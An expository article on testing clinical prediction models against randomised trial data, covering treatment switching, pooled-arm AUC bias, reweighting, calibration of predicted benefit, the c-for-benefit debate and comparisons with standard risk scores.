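In the last row, a model with correct average predictions appears to overestimate risk by a factor of more than two, and weighting doesn't help. A hidden predictor doesn't cause this error in a trial, but using only the control arm reduces precision somewhat. The ratio's standard deviation across simulations was 0.11, compared with 0.09 when all 1,000 people stayed untreated.

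### Switching, drop-out and entry criteria

The control arm gives the risk of people assigned to no treatment, which equals the untreated risk only if they stay untreated. Suppose doctors in the hospital's trial become worried about 100 of the 250 severe control patients and treat them anyway. Deaths occur in 20 of these patients, 60 of the other 150 severe patients and 25 of the 250 mild ones, so 105 of the 500 control patients die, or 21%. Leaving out the 100 who switched gives 85 deaths among 400, which is also about 21%. Either way, a model that correctly predicts an untreated risk of 25% seems to overestimate risk.

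Weighting the control patients who stayed untreated would bring the estimate back to 25%, but the analyst would need to know each patient's severity, since doctors switched the others to treatment because of it. The trial then loses its main advantage over routine records, although Pajouheshnia, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) point out in *When and how to use data from randomised trials* that trials tend to record such changes better. Non-adherence also causes a problem in the treated arm. If many people stop taking a drug, the arm's outcomes reflect the risk among everyone offered the drug, and a model that correctly predicts risk under continuous treatment will seem to underestimate it.

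Drop-out has much the same effect as switching. If 50 of the severe control patients left the trial before anyone learned their outcome, the death rate among the rest would be about 23%.

How a trial's entry criteria affect the test depends on whether the model includes the characteristics used to select patients. Trials often exclude people who are frail or have several illnesses, and those who consent may differ from those who refuse. If the hospital's trial admitted only mild cases, 10% of its control arm would die. A model based on age and sex that predicted 25% would then look badly wrong, although 25% is right for the hospital's patients as a whole. If the model included severity, the trial would fairly test its predictions, but only for mild cases.

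Trial patients can differ greatly from ordinary ones. *Assessment of a Clinical Trial–Derived Survival Model* (Coquet, Bievre and colleagues, 2021) studied 2,113 men with advanced prostate cancer and found that predictions from models trained on trial data did not generalise to patients in hospital records. The two populations differed substantially, as did the variables available for each.

Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019) list several problems besides close monitoring and short follow-up. A placebo can change an outcome such as pain. Trial staff may also measure predictors more accurately than clinic staff do, so a score may perform worse in the clinic than in the trial.

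Many trials are also too small for reliable validation, which takes at least several hundred events. Three of the five trial-based validation studies they list had 105 or fewer. Using only the control arm makes the shortage worse because it discards half of the data.

### What goes wrong when both arms are pooled

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, looked for a way to use the treated arm too. Their main example is hospital readmission, which hospitals often try to prevent by phoning recently discharged patients. Some hospitals use a fixed rule to decide whom to call, such as a score above 10 on LACE, a standard index of readmission risk. Inverse probability weighting can't work under such a rule, because everyone above the cut-off gets a call. If the hospital paused the calls to test a new score, it would have to find other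 work for the team that makes them. In a trial, the team can keep calling some patients while others get no call.

The quantity they want is a score's AUC for the outcome without the intervention. The simplest way to include the treated arm is to calculate the AUC in each arm and average the two, weighted by the arms' sizes. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens derive the resulting error:

true AUC − pooled AUC = αδ − βσ.

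Here δ is the amount by which the true AUC exceeds 0.5, and σ is the covariance between a patient's rank in the score, from 0 to 1, and the change that treatment makes to that patient's risk. The other two terms depend only on the trial:

α = πτ(1 − μ₀ − μ₁) / [μ₁(1 − μ₁)] and β = π / [μ₁(1 − μ₁)],

where π is the share of patients treated, μ₀ and μ₁ are the risks in the control and treated arms, and τ is μ₁ − μ₀.

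In the hospital's trial, π is 0.5, μ₀ is 0.25 and μ₁ is 0.125, which makes α −0.36 and β 4.57. The model that predicts 40% for severe cases and 10% for mild ones has a true AUC of 0.70, so δ is 0.20. Treatment lowers risk by 20 percentage points in severe cases and 5 in mild ones, so σ is −0.019. The error is −0.071 + 0.086, or about 0.014. Calculating the AUC directly gives 0.70 in the control arm and 0.67 in the treated arm, and their average of 0.686 is also 0.014 below the true AUC.

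Pooling can reverse the order of scores because σ differs from score to score. An error of 0.014 would rarely matter if every score had it. Suppose that treatment instead lowered the risk of severe cases from 40% to 5% and did nothing for mild ones. The severity model's AUC would still be 0.70 in the control arm, but it would fall to 0.41 in the treated arm, where severe cases would have a lower risk than mild ones. The average is about 0.55. A model based on age, with an AUC of 0.60 in both arms, would therefore rank higher, although it predicts untreated risk less well.

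The general rule is that pooling selects the wrong model, apart from chance, when

pooled AUC of the winner − pooled AUC of the loser < β × (σ of the winner − σ of the loser).

This condition comes from the proof of the paper's second theorem; the printed statement reverses the inequality and has δ in place of σ. If the treatment is helpful, a higher σ means that more of a score's high predictions go to people whom the treatment helps little. Those people still have events in the treated arm, which makes the score look better than it is. If the winning model's σ is no higher than the losing model's, pooling selects the right model.

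### Reweighting the treated arm

Randomisation makes the treated patients a random sample of everyone in the trial, comparable to the control patients except in their outcomes. The analyst can therefore try to reconstruct the outcomes the treated patients would have had without treatment. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens do this in two ways.

In the first approach, the analyst fits a model of untreated risk to the control arm and applies it to the treated patients. A treated patient with an estimated untreated risk of 40% counts as 0.4 of a death and 0.6 of a survivor. The hospital's 250 treated severe cases therefore count as 100 deaths and 150 survivors, and its 250 treated mild cases count as 25 deaths and 225 survivors. This is the same mix as in the control arm, so the AUC returns to 0.70.

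The second way adjusts the treated patients' actual outcomes using an estimate of the treatment's effect. Among the treated severe cases, 50 died, and an effect of 20 percentage points means that treatment prevented another 50 deaths, so 100 would have died without treatment. Among the treated mild cases, about 12 or 13 died and treatment prevented about the same number of deaths, so 25 would have died without it.

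The method, called nuisance parameter weighting, averages the AUCs from these two calculations and then combines the result with the AUC from the control arm. The "nuisance parameters" are the untreated risk and the treatment effect, which the analyst has to estimate although neither is the object of the study. The method is unbiased in theory if those estimates are, but this condition is hard to meet because most trials are too small to estimate the treatment effect well for each kind of patient.

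The first calculation is also partly circular, because it gives the highest AUC to whichever score ranks patients most like the analyst's model of untreated risk. If that model leaves out something important, a score that leaves out the same thing gains an unfair advantage. The observed outcomes in the control arm limit this problem but do not remove it.

### Tests with known answers

Chen, Sjoding and Wiens first tested the method on 100,000 simulated people with 20 characteristics, half of them randomly assigned to treatment. They trained 65 models of varying quality and calculated each model's true AUC from all the untreated people. They then drew samples of 200 people, about the size of a small trial, and compared estimates of the AUC from the control arm alone, from simple pooling and from reweighting.

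This test used the true untreated risks and treatment effects, with random noise added, instead of estimating them. With little noise, reweighting had the smallest average error for every model when treatment changed the average risk by 20 percentage points. With a lot of noise, it still did better than the control arm for most models, but it did better than simple pooling only for models with a true AUC of at least 0.7. Reweighting also ranked the models more accurately than the control arm did, across a wide range of treatment effects.

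Random noise is a mild error, however, because it partly cancels out over many patients. A real model of untreated risk that omits frailty would be wrong in the same direction for every frail patient.

The next test is more convincing because it used real patients and the researchers had to estimate everything from the sample. It drew on records of 15,806 people with urinary tract infections. A laboratory had tested the bacteria from each infection against several antibiotics, so the records show whether the bacteria resisted each drug, whichever one the patient took. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens randomly assigned each person to one of the two most common drugs, with nitrofurantoin as the treatment and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole as the control. The outcome was resistance to the assigned drug. They could then hide the result for the other drug from the method and use it to check the method's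 estimates.

They ranked 31 models by how well each predicted resistance to the control drug. In samples of up to 1,000 people, reweighting ranked the models more accurately than using the control arm alone, though its advantage shrank as the samples grew. Simple pooling ranked them less accurately than the control arm alone, although it had improved the ranking in the simulation. The average difference between the drugs, 8.6 percentage points, was no larger than in many of the simulated settings, but far more pairs of models met the condition for choosing the worse model. A modest average treatment effect therefore does not guarantee that pooling is safe.

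### The Michigan readmission trial

The third test used a real trial at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital, that randomly assigned 1,518 discharged patients to receive a check-in phone call or not. Within 30 days, 152 of the 876 patients assigned a call (17.4%) and 124 of the 642 in the control arm (19.3%) had an unplanned readmission. The hospital was using the LACE score and wanted to know whether to adopt a newer one from Epic, a maker of health record software.

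The researchers repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from the trial and recorded how often each method showed a significantly higher AUC for Epic than for LACE. This proportion is the method's statistical power, assuming Epic's AUC really is higher.

| Method | Trial patients needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Control arm only | Over 1,000 |
| Simple pooling | Close to 500 |
| Reweighting | About 200 |

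Needing only a fifth as many patients would make such comparisons feasible for many more hospitals, but there are two reasons for caution. First, simple pooling also halved the number of patients needed, even though it is biased, so reaching significance with fewer patients does not show that a method is more accurate. Showing that would also require checking how often reweighting finds a difference between two equally good scores, and the study measured only power. Second, reweighting depends on a model of untreated risk, which is likely to be poor when fitted to few events. In a sample of 200, about 84 people are in the control arm and about 16 of them are readmitted.

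The trial's entry criteria may also have affected the comparison. If the hospital offered calls mainly to patients with high LACE scores, the trial would contain a narrow range of those scores, which would lower LACE's AUC.

The phone calls lowered readmissions by only 1.9 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial is therefore a weak test of how well reweighting removes a large treatment effect, and the antibiotic data remain the better evidence.

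The trial tested how well Epic and LACE rank patients by their risk without a phone call, which is useful to know for any score used to decide who gets a call. Both are standard risk scores, so the trial did not test a model built to predict risk under a chosen treatment. Epic's higher AUC also does not show that its predicted risks are accurate. To check calibration, the hospital could compare Epic's average predicted risk in the control arm with the 19.3% of patients in that arm who returned.

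### A stroke model tested on MR CLEAN

A more direct test of counterfactual prediction is to build a model on routine records and compare its predictions with the outcomes in both arms of a trial. *Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects in Acute Ischemic Stroke with Causal Transformation Models* (Herzog, Dürr and colleagues, 2026) did this for thrombectomy, the removal of a clot blocking an artery in the brain. The trial was MR CLEAN, which randomly assigned 500 patients to thrombectomy plus usual care or to usual care alone. A good outcome was a score of 2 or less at three months on a disability scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

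The records came from five European stroke centres, where doctors had chosen the treatment. Among all 1,803 patients, 52.6% of those who had a thrombectomy had a good outcome, compared with 60.7% of the others. The treatment looks harmful because doctors used it for much more severe strokes. Herzog and colleagues kept the 1,275 patients whose strokes were severe enough to meet one of the MR CLEAN trial's entry criteria. They drew a diagram of which variables influence which and fitted a regression for each variable. They then predicted every MR CLEAN patient's chance of a good outcome with and without thrombectomy, given age, stroke severity and disability before the stroke.

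| | Usual care | Thrombectomy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted good outcomes | 38.3% | 49.1% | 10.8 points |
| Observed in MR CLEAN | 19.1% | 32.6% | 13.5 points |
| 95% interval for the observed figure | 14.6% to 24.4% | 26.7% to 39.0% | 5.1 to 21.9 points |

The predicted average benefit of 10.8 points lies well within the trial's interval, and Herzog and colleagues present this as support for the model. The support is weak because the interval is so wide that predictions from many wrong models would also fall inside it. Among the 1,275 patients used to build the model, 47.6% did well with thrombectomy and 39.6% without it. That raw difference of 8 points, unadjusted for confounding, is also inside the interval. So is the estimate from a version of the model fitted to all 1,803 patients, which was lower than 10.8 points.

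Even a precise match with the trial's average effect would not validate the predictions for individual patients. Suppose that thrombectomy raised the chance of a good outcome by 27 percentage points for half of the patients and did nothing for the rest, for an average of 13.5 points. A model that predicted 13.5 points for everyone would match that average. A model that swapped the two halves would match it too, but using its predictions would direct treatment to the patients who gain nothing from it.

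The stroke model could not have detected such a difference, because Herzog and colleagues assumed that thrombectomy has the same effect on every patient's log-odds. This is a reasonable precaution with 1,275 patients, but it means the predicted benefit varies only with a patient's chance of doing well without the procedure. The predicted benefit also cannot be negative, so the model cannot identify patients whom thrombectomy would harm.

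The model failed to predict the two risks themselves accurately. It predicted twice as many good outcomes as the trial observed under usual care, and about 50% more under thrombectomy. Both predictions are far outside their intervals. The errors, of 19.2 and 16.5 percentage points, are in the same direction, so they nearly cancel when one risk is subtracted from the other. Herzog and colleagues call the predictions "slightly over-optimistic", which understates the errors. A family told that a patient has a 38% chance of recovering well without the procedure, when the true figure is 19%, has been badly misinformed, even if the benefit they are told about is roughly right.

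The researchers suggest that the model's predictions may be too optimistic because it was trained on patients with milder strokes. However, severity is one of the model's inputs, so a correct model would have accounted for this difference. The model's estimate of the effect of severity may be wrong for the worst strokes, the trial patients may have differed from the training patients in ways that the three predictors do not capture, or there may be unmeasured confounding. The trial shows that the predictions are wrong, but not which of these explanations is right.

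An analyst could shift the predictions until their average matched the trial. That might produce a better model for patients like those in MR CLEAN, but the recalibrated model would need a new test. Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2017) also warn that recalibrating before validation can hide a model's faults.

Herzog and colleagues also divided the treated patients into five groups by their predicted chance of a good outcome. Groups with higher predictions had better outcomes. This supports the model's ranking of prognosis among patients who have a thrombectomy, but it doesn't show which patients benefit most from the procedure. Older patients with severe strokes could do worse than others afterwards and still gain more from it.

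Comparing a model's average predicted treatment effect with trials is most useful for exposing large errors. It exposed them for blood pressure drugs in the New Zealand cohort and for statins in the British records. Those comparisons used published trial results, so they could check only the effect of treatment. With patient-level data, as in the stroke study, researchers can also check the predicted risks with and without treatment. This matters because a model may get the average difference between them roughly right even when both are wrong. Conversely, *Machine learning methods for estimating personalized treatment effects* (2026) reports that 17 methods predicted outcomes well in two large trials, but their estimates of individual benefit did not replicate.

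## Randomised trial data as a test of predicted benefit

The stroke model's errors nearly cancelled because both of its predictions were too optimistic. Errors in opposite directions add up in the predicted benefit. Suppose a patient's risk of death is 12% without treatment and 9% with it, a true benefit of 3 percentage points. A model that predicts 14% and 7% is wrong by only 2 points on each risk but predicts a benefit of 7 points. If it predicts 10% and 11%, the predicted benefit is −1 point, and a doctor would conclude that the treatment does harm.

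In a letter, *Prediction of Platelet Transfusion Outcomes in Preterm Newborns With Severe Thrombocytopenia*, Smit, Kent and Krijthe (2026) discuss models that predict the risk of bleeding or death under two transfusion strategies. The models had predicted both risks reasonably well in new patients, but Smit and colleagues warn that the difference between the risks could still be wrong. The developers had also built a separate model for each strategy, which tends to exaggerate how much the benefit varies between patients.

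The model that predicts outcomes best can still predict benefit poorly. Efthimiou, Hoogland and colleagues (2023) compared two models on 1,000 simulated patients in *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*. One model had a smaller error for outcomes (1.03 against 1.08) but a much larger error for benefit (0.42 against 0.12), because it left out the interaction between treatment and a characteristic that changed the treatment's effect.

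### Why nobody can observe an individual's benefit

A trial, like routine records, shows each patient's outcome under only one treatment, however many patients it recruits. If 12% of untreated patients and 9% of treated patients die, the treatment may save 3 in every 100 people and harm nobody, or it may save 12 and kill 9 others. The death rates would be the same in both cases. In a crossover study, patients receive both treatments at different times, but comparing one person's results requires strong assumptions, and the design can't be used when the outcome is death.

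Researchers can instead test the average effect among patients with similar predictions. A model calculates predicted benefit from characteristics recorded before treatment, so randomisation makes the treated and untreated patients comparable within any group defined by it. If the model predicts that treatment lowers the risk of death by 3 percentage points in a large group, the death rate should be about 3 points lower among the treated patients than among the untreated ones. The test requires a trial that was not used to fit the model, because otherwise chance patterns in the data will make the predictions look better than they are.

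### Calibration of benefit by groups

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 8,000 people to treatment or no treatment. An analyst divides them into quarters by predicted benefit, and each quarter has 1,000 people in each arm.

| Quarter | Predicted benefit | Untreated deaths | Treated deaths | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1 point | 60 | 40 | 2 points |
| Second | 2 points | 80 | 50 | 3 points |
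| Third | 4 points | 110 | 80 | 3 points |
| Highest | 7 points | 150 | 110 | 4 points |

The average predicted benefit of 3 points is correct, but the predictions range over 8 points and the observed benefits over only 2. A line through the four results has a slope of 0.24, compared with 1 for a well-calibrated model. The model also predicts harm for a quarter of the patients, who in fact benefit.

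Smit and colleagues recommend this comparison as a practical option until researchers agree on a better one. But the boundaries between groups are arbitrary, and the results are imprecise. Even with 2,000 people in the highest quarter, the 95% interval for its observed benefit runs from about 1 to 7 points.

Efthimiou and colleagues also describe a regression that uses every patient without grouping them. For a yes/no outcome, it is

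logit P(Y = 1) = b₀ + b₁ logit(p₀) + b₂ (A × B),

where p₀ is the model's predicted risk without treatment, A is 1 for treated patients, and B is the predicted effect of treatment on the log-odds. If b₂ is 1, the predicted effects vary by the right amount. A value below 1 means that the model exaggerates the variation. Hoogland, Efthimiou and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions*, use a similar regression but take the risks in each arm from models fitted to independent data. Either version can mislead if the relationship between predicted and true effects isn't a straight line on this scale.

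### A calibration test without groups or curves

In *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2026, first posted in December 2025), Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues developed a test that does not require grouping patients or assuming the shape of a curve.

The analyst puts the patients in order from the lowest predicted benefit to the highest. After each patient k, she estimates how many events treatment would prevent if all k patients so far received it, and subtracts the number the model predicts:

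C_k = (1/n) × [k × (untreated risk − treated risk among the first k) − sum of the first k predicted benefits].

In the example, treating all 2,000 people in the lowest quarter would prevent about 40 deaths, but the model predicts that it would cause 20 extra deaths, a gap of 60. The gap grows to 80 by the end of the second quarter, falls to 60 by the end of the third, and returns to zero by the end of the fourth. Dividing the largest gap by 8,000 gives a maximum cumulative error of 1 percentage point. This rise and fall is typical of a model that underestimates small benefits and overestimates large ones.

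If the model is well calibrated, the gap should only wander randomly around zero. After rescaling, Sadatsafavi and colleagues compare its path with Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of random wandering. Their preferred test has two parts. The first checks whether the average predicted benefit is right by testing whether the path ends near zero. The second measures how far the path strays from a straight line between its ends. The analyst combines the two results into a single p-value. In the example, only the second check could find the fault.

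One version of the test uses the model's predicted risks without treatment and raises too many false alarms if those are wrong. Another version needs only the predicted benefits, although its mathematical justification is incomplete. The two had almost the same power in simulations. They detected miscalibration well with 10,000 patients and detected pronounced miscalibration with 2,500, but with 500 they often missed miscalibration. A high p-value from a small trial is therefore not evidence of good calibration. So far, the test works only for yes/no outcomes in randomised trials.

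### The c-for-benefit

David van Klaveren and colleagues proposed the c-for-benefit in 2018 to measure how well a model ranks patients by benefit. The analyst matches each treated patient with a similar untreated one. The pair's observed benefit is 1 if only the untreated patient has the event, −1 if only the treated patient does, and 0 if both have the same outcome. The pair's predicted benefit is the average of the two patients' predicted benefits.

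| Pair | Predicted benefit | Untreated patient | Treated patient | Observed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 points | Died | Survived | 1 |
| B | 4 points | Survived | Survived | 0 |
| C | 3 points | Died | Survived | 1 |
| D | 1 point | Survived | Died | −1 |

The analyst then compares every two pairs whose observed benefits differ. A and C are tied, which leaves five comparisons. In four of them, all except B against C, the pair with the greater observed benefit also has the higher predicted benefit, so the c-for-benefit is 4/5, or 0.8. As with the ordinary c-index, a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects* (2025) uses a version for outcomes followed over time, which compares benefits at a fixed horizon.

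#### What the critics found

Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2022) showed in *Methodological concerns about "concordance-statistic for benefit" as a measure of discrimination* that the best possible predictions can score below chance, because the score depends only on which patient benefits more and not on by how much. In their example, surgery helps 74% of patients with low-grade tumours and harms 25%, an average benefit of 49 points. It helps 68% of patients with high-grade tumours and harms 14%, an average benefit of 54 points. The best model therefore ranks high-grade patients first. But in random pairs with one patient from each group, the low-grade patient benefits more 23.8% of the time and the high-grade patient only 22.2%. The model scores 0.491, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

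The example may overstate the problem for real trials. Matching two different people treats a patient's outcomes with and without treatment as independent, given the recorded characteristics. When Xia and colleagues searched for cases where this independence held, the lowest score for the best predictions was 0.483, and most were very close to 0.5.

The independence assumption is questionable. A treatment that saves 3 people in 100 and one that saves 12 and kills 9 produce the same trial data but different individual benefits, so the true c-for-benefit depends on how many patients the treatment saves and how many it kills, which no trial can determine.

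The score also depends on how the analyst forms the pairs. Xia and colleagues compared matching on characteristics with matching on predicted benefit in about half a million simulated populations. The scores usually differed by less than 0.05, but the largest difference was 0.25.

Hoogland and colleagues explain that matching on predicted benefit can pair patients with very different baseline risks. Treatment might lower one patient's risk from 5% to 2% and another's from 60% to 57%. Both have a predicted benefit of 3 percentage points, so they could form a pair. If the higher-risk patient is the treated one, the pair's expected "observed benefit" is 5% − 57% = −52 percentage points. Such mismatches add noise unrelated to treatment and pull the score towards 0.5.

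#### The reply and the model-based alternative

The measure's proponents responded by changing it. In *Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice*, Van Klaveren, Maas and Kent (2023) redefined a pair's predicted benefit as the untreated patient's predicted risk without treatment minus the treated patient's predicted risk with it. Under this definition, the prediction for the mismatched pair is −52 points, the same as the expected observation. In *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect*, Maas, Kent and colleagues (2023) also match on patient characteristics, so that every model is evaluated on the same pairs.

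Hoogland and colleagues object that this rewards a model for identifying the sicker of two patients, which is a matter of prognosis, not benefit. In their simulations, the original measure was slightly too low and the revised one too high.

They propose calculating the score without pairs. The analyst fits her own models of risk with and without treatment to the validation data. For every two patients, she calculates the probability that one would benefit more than the other, then checks how often the model under test ranks them the same way, giving more weight to the more probable differences. In new samples of 1,000 patients, this version was almost unbiased and its typical error was 0.022 to 0.025, compared with 0.023 to 0.029 for the original score and 0.029 to 0.031 for the revised one. The improvement over the original is small, and it depends on the analyst's own models being right.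 The calculation still treats each patient's two outcomes as independent.

Xia and colleagues prefer the concentration of benefit, which measures how unevenly benefit is spread across patients. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average benefit to the average of the larger benefit in randomly chosen pairs of patients. If half of patients gain 1 point and half gain 5, the average is 3, the average of the larger benefit is 4, and the concentration is 0.25. Bouvier, Peyrot and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the influence of treatment-effect heterogeneity on discrimination*, found a serious flaw in this measure. If the average benefit is zero, the concentration is always 1, the maximum, even if half of patients gain a tenth of a point and the other half lose a tenth.

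Bouvier and colleagues also calculated the c-for-benefit that perfect predictions of average benefit would achieve under 20 distributions of treatment effects. The scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.98, and the highest required many patients with a near-certain large benefit and many with a near-certain large harm. A score of 0.55 may therefore mean that the model is poor or that there is little variation to predict.

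No version of the c-for-benefit can replace a calibration check. Maas and colleagues took a model that was correct for their simulated patients and tripled its treatment interactions, so that it greatly exaggerated how much benefit varied between patients. The c-for-benefit fell only from 0.639 to 0.628, while the average calibration error rose from 0.2 to 4.3 percentage points.

### The expected outcome if treatment followed the model

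A doctor may care more about whether patients would do better if she followed the model than about the ranking. A randomised trial can test this because chance assigns some patients to the treatment the model would have recommended. In depression research, *The Personalized Advantage Index* compared patients who received their predicted better treatment with those who received the other.

In the trial of 8,000 people, the model recommends treatment for everyone except the lowest quarter. The analyst takes the death rate of the untreated patients in that quarter and of the treated patients in the others:

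(6% + 5% + 8% + 11%) / 4 = 7.5%.

| Policy | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 10% |
| Do the opposite of what the model recommends | 9.5% |
| Treat a random 75% of patients | 7.75% |
| Follow the model | 7.5% |
| Treat everybody | 7% |

Following the model does better than following the opposite policy and slightly better than treating the same share of patients at random. But it does worse than treating everybody, because it withholds a helpful treatment from a quarter of patients. Some measures compare a model only with the opposite policy, and a developer who reports only that comparison could make this model look useful.

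If treatment has side effects, the analyst can subtract a penalty for each person treated. If patients consider the side effects as bad as a 1-point increase in the risk of death, treating everybody has a net benefit of 3 − 1 = 2 points, while following the model has a net benefit of 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75 points. The model would do better only if the side effects outweighed the 2-point benefit in the lowest quarter.

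Efthimiou and colleagues applied this measure to 1,032 patients with depression in a trial that randomly assigned them to switch from sertraline to mirtazapine or to take both. Two models predicted remission about equally well, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.76. For one, a logistic regression, the observed benefit tended to fall as the predicted benefit rose. The other, which combined many decision trees, did better, but using it to choose treatments would have raised remission by only 0.5 percentage points (interval −3.0 to 3.9) compared with giving everyone both drugs. These results come from cross-validation within a single trial, not from an external test.

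### Why the samples must be so large

An estimate of benefit combines the random error of two estimated risks. Comparing benefit between two groups combines the error of four, and the difference to detect is usually smaller. The table shows roughly how many people a trial like the example would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, with patients split in half by predicted benefit.

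| Question | True difference | People in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Does untreated risk differ between the halves? | 13% against 7% | 1,600 |
| Does treatment lower the average risk? | 10% against 7% | 2,700 |
| Does benefit differ between the halves? | 3.5 points against 2.5 | 96,000 |

The trial of 8,000 people is therefore large enough to test the predicted risks but much too small to confirm the real variation in benefit. It takes fewer people to refute a model that greatly exaggerates this variation. The model here predicts benefits of 5.5 and 0.5 points in the two halves, and about 6,000 people would be enough to show that the true difference is smaller than 5 points.

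Hoogland and colleagues found that reusing the development data is a poor solution to the shortage, and they recommend testing on independent data instead. Resampling methods reduced the bias in their measures but usually added so much random error that the estimates became no more accurate. They concluded that even the Third International Stroke Trial, a large trial with 3,035 patients, contained too little signal to guide treatment reliably.

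### Results in patients the models had not seen

One of the largest tests used GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks. Among its 30,510 patients, 30-day mortality was 6.3% with tPA and 7.3% with streptokinase, according to an abstract in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers (MEMTAB)*. Sadatsafavi and colleagues fitted a model to the 13,342 patients outside the United States, allowing the relative effect of treatment to vary with age and sex. They then tested the model's predictions of benefit from tPA on the 17,168 American patients.

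The calibration test gave a p-value of 0.06 in both versions, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and Sadatsafavi and colleagues consider the results compatible with good calibration. The average observed benefit was 1.2 percentage points and the average predicted benefit only about 0.75, so the model underestimated the benefit by more than a third. The American patients also came from the same trial as the others, which makes this an easier test than a new trial would be.

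They then refitted the same model to a random tenth of the development patients, about 1,330 people. This time the predicted variation did not replicate. The model underestimated benefit where it predicted little and overestimated it where it predicted a lot (p < 0.0001). On average, it predicted that tPA would raise mortality by about 0.9 percentage points, but the drug lowered it by 1.2. The predictors and formula were the same, so the model failed because it was fitted to too few patients, and many trials are no larger than this sample.

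The faulty model also failed clearly in a random tenth of the American patients, about 1,700 people. In that sample, the model fitted to all the development patients had p-values of 0.54 and 0.41, although its average error was at least 1.4 points, more than the average benefit in the full American group. Anyone who looked only at the p-values would think it had done better there than in the full group.

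Maas and colleagues tested three models of how much an intensive lifestyle programme lowers the risk of diabetes. Their sample was smaller, with 617 held-out participants from the Diabetes Prevention Program, a trial in people at high risk. The models had c-for-benefit values of 0.660, 0.664 and 0.677 and did not differ significantly on any measure, so the test could not establish which one to use.

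Smit and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Takahashi and colleagues of SYNTAX II, an earlier model for heart patients choosing between stents and bypass surgery. The model predicted survival reasonably well after both procedures, with c-indexes of 0.64 to 0.69 and calibration curves close to the ideal, but its predicted benefits had little or no relation to the observed ones. A patient could therefore have received a believable survival estimate for each procedure and still had no good reason to prefer the one with the higher estimate.

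Predictions of harm need the same test, since patients weigh harm against benefit. *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment* used data from two trials, SPRINT and ACCORD. A model of serious adverse events, with predictors chosen by a standard method, failed its calibration test and did not correctly separate people for whom intensive treatment added more risk from those for whom it added less.

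## Comparisons with standard risk scores

A health service that already uses a standard risk score will want to know whether a counterfactual model would do better. Most comparisons concern statins and heart disease, but a few studies cover other decisions.

Counterfactual models and standard risk scores are difficult to compare fairly because they estimate different quantities. A standard score has the advantage when both are tested on observed outcomes, because it predicts risk under the care that patients actually received. To compare them on untreated risk, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without treatment. They often base this estimate on the same assumptions they used to build the counterfactual model, which favors that model.

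### Statins in the MESA cohort

Boyer and colleagues used the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which recruited 6,814 Americans aged 45 to 84 between 2000 and 2002. They selected 4,149 people who had no cardiovascular disease, had never taken a statin, and met the other criteria for considering statins under American guidelines. Over ten years, 288 of them had a heart attack or a stroke caused by a blocked artery, or died of coronary heart disease. The researchers excluded people who dropped out or died of something else first. They used half the data to fit the models and half to test them.

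Both models were logistic regressions with the same predictors, including age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The standard model did not account for statin use. For the counterfactual model, the researchers censored people when they started a statin and reweighted the rest. MESA examined people only every 18 to 24 months, so the researchers picked a random month between two examinations as each person's starting date.

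| Outcomes used in the test | Brier score, standard | Brier score, counterfactual | AUC, standard | AUC, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.710 | 0.708 |
| Without statins, conditional loss | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.719 | 0.727 |
| Without statins, weighting | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.753 | 0.778 |
| Without statins, doubly robust | 0.090 | 0.087 | 0.740 | 0.751 |

The counterfactual model did slightly better than the standard model on every estimate of performance without statins, but slightly worse on observed outcomes. The doubly robust Brier scores differ by only 0.003, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.005. Both models were tested on the same patients, so the difference may be more certain than those standard errors imply, but Boyer and colleagues do not report a standard error for it.

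The article's text reports an AUC 3% to 10% lower without statins, but its table shows a higher AUC for both models. The AUC can be higher while the Brier score is worse, because the Brier score also depends on how common the event is. Predicting the average risk for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.065 if 7% of people have the event and 0.090 if 10% do.

The rise in the Brier score is nevertheless suspiciously large. If statins cut risk by a quarter, as in trials, and everyone had taken them from the start, withdrawing them would raise the standard model's score from 0.069 to little more than 0.09. The weighting estimate is 0.109, even though many participants never took a statin. Chance could explain part of the excess, since that estimate has a standard error of 0.013. But the three estimates differ by two to three standard errors, which Boyer and colleagues take as a sign that at least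 one of the auxiliary models is wrong.

Calibration gives a better reason to prefer the counterfactual model. The standard model generally underestimated risk without statins, as expected if statins work, and the counterfactual model's predictions were closer to the estimated risk. However, the researchers used the same kind of weights, for staying off statins, to fit the counterfactual model and to draw the calibration curves. If doctors prescribed statins for reasons not recorded in MESA, the same error would affect both the model and the curves.

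### Treatment drop-in in English records

Sperrin and colleagues (2018) tested their marginal structural model on simulated patients and then on real ones. Each simulated patient had one risk factor, which could stand for cholesterol, and one treatment, both recorded at two times. Treatment at either time halved the odds of the event, and doctors gave it more often to patients with high cholesterol. The researchers fitted four models to 10,000 patients and applied them to 100,000 others who never received treatment.

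The table shows the share of patients whose predicted risk exceeded the 40% treatment threshold. In this version, half of the patients in the development data were on treatment at each time point, and treatment did not change cholesterol.

| Model | Patients above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Ignores treatment | 2.9% |
| Fitted only to patients untreated at the first time | 14.9% |
| Includes treatment at the first time as a predictor | 15.1% |
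| Marginal structural model | 29.2% |

The marginal structural model was well calibrated, so about 29% of patients qualified for treatment. About nine-tenths of them would not have qualified under the model that ignores treatment, and nearly half would not have qualified under the other two models. These errors were smaller when only 20% of patients were on treatment at each time. In a simulated randomised trial, including treatment as a predictor worked as well as the marginal structural model.

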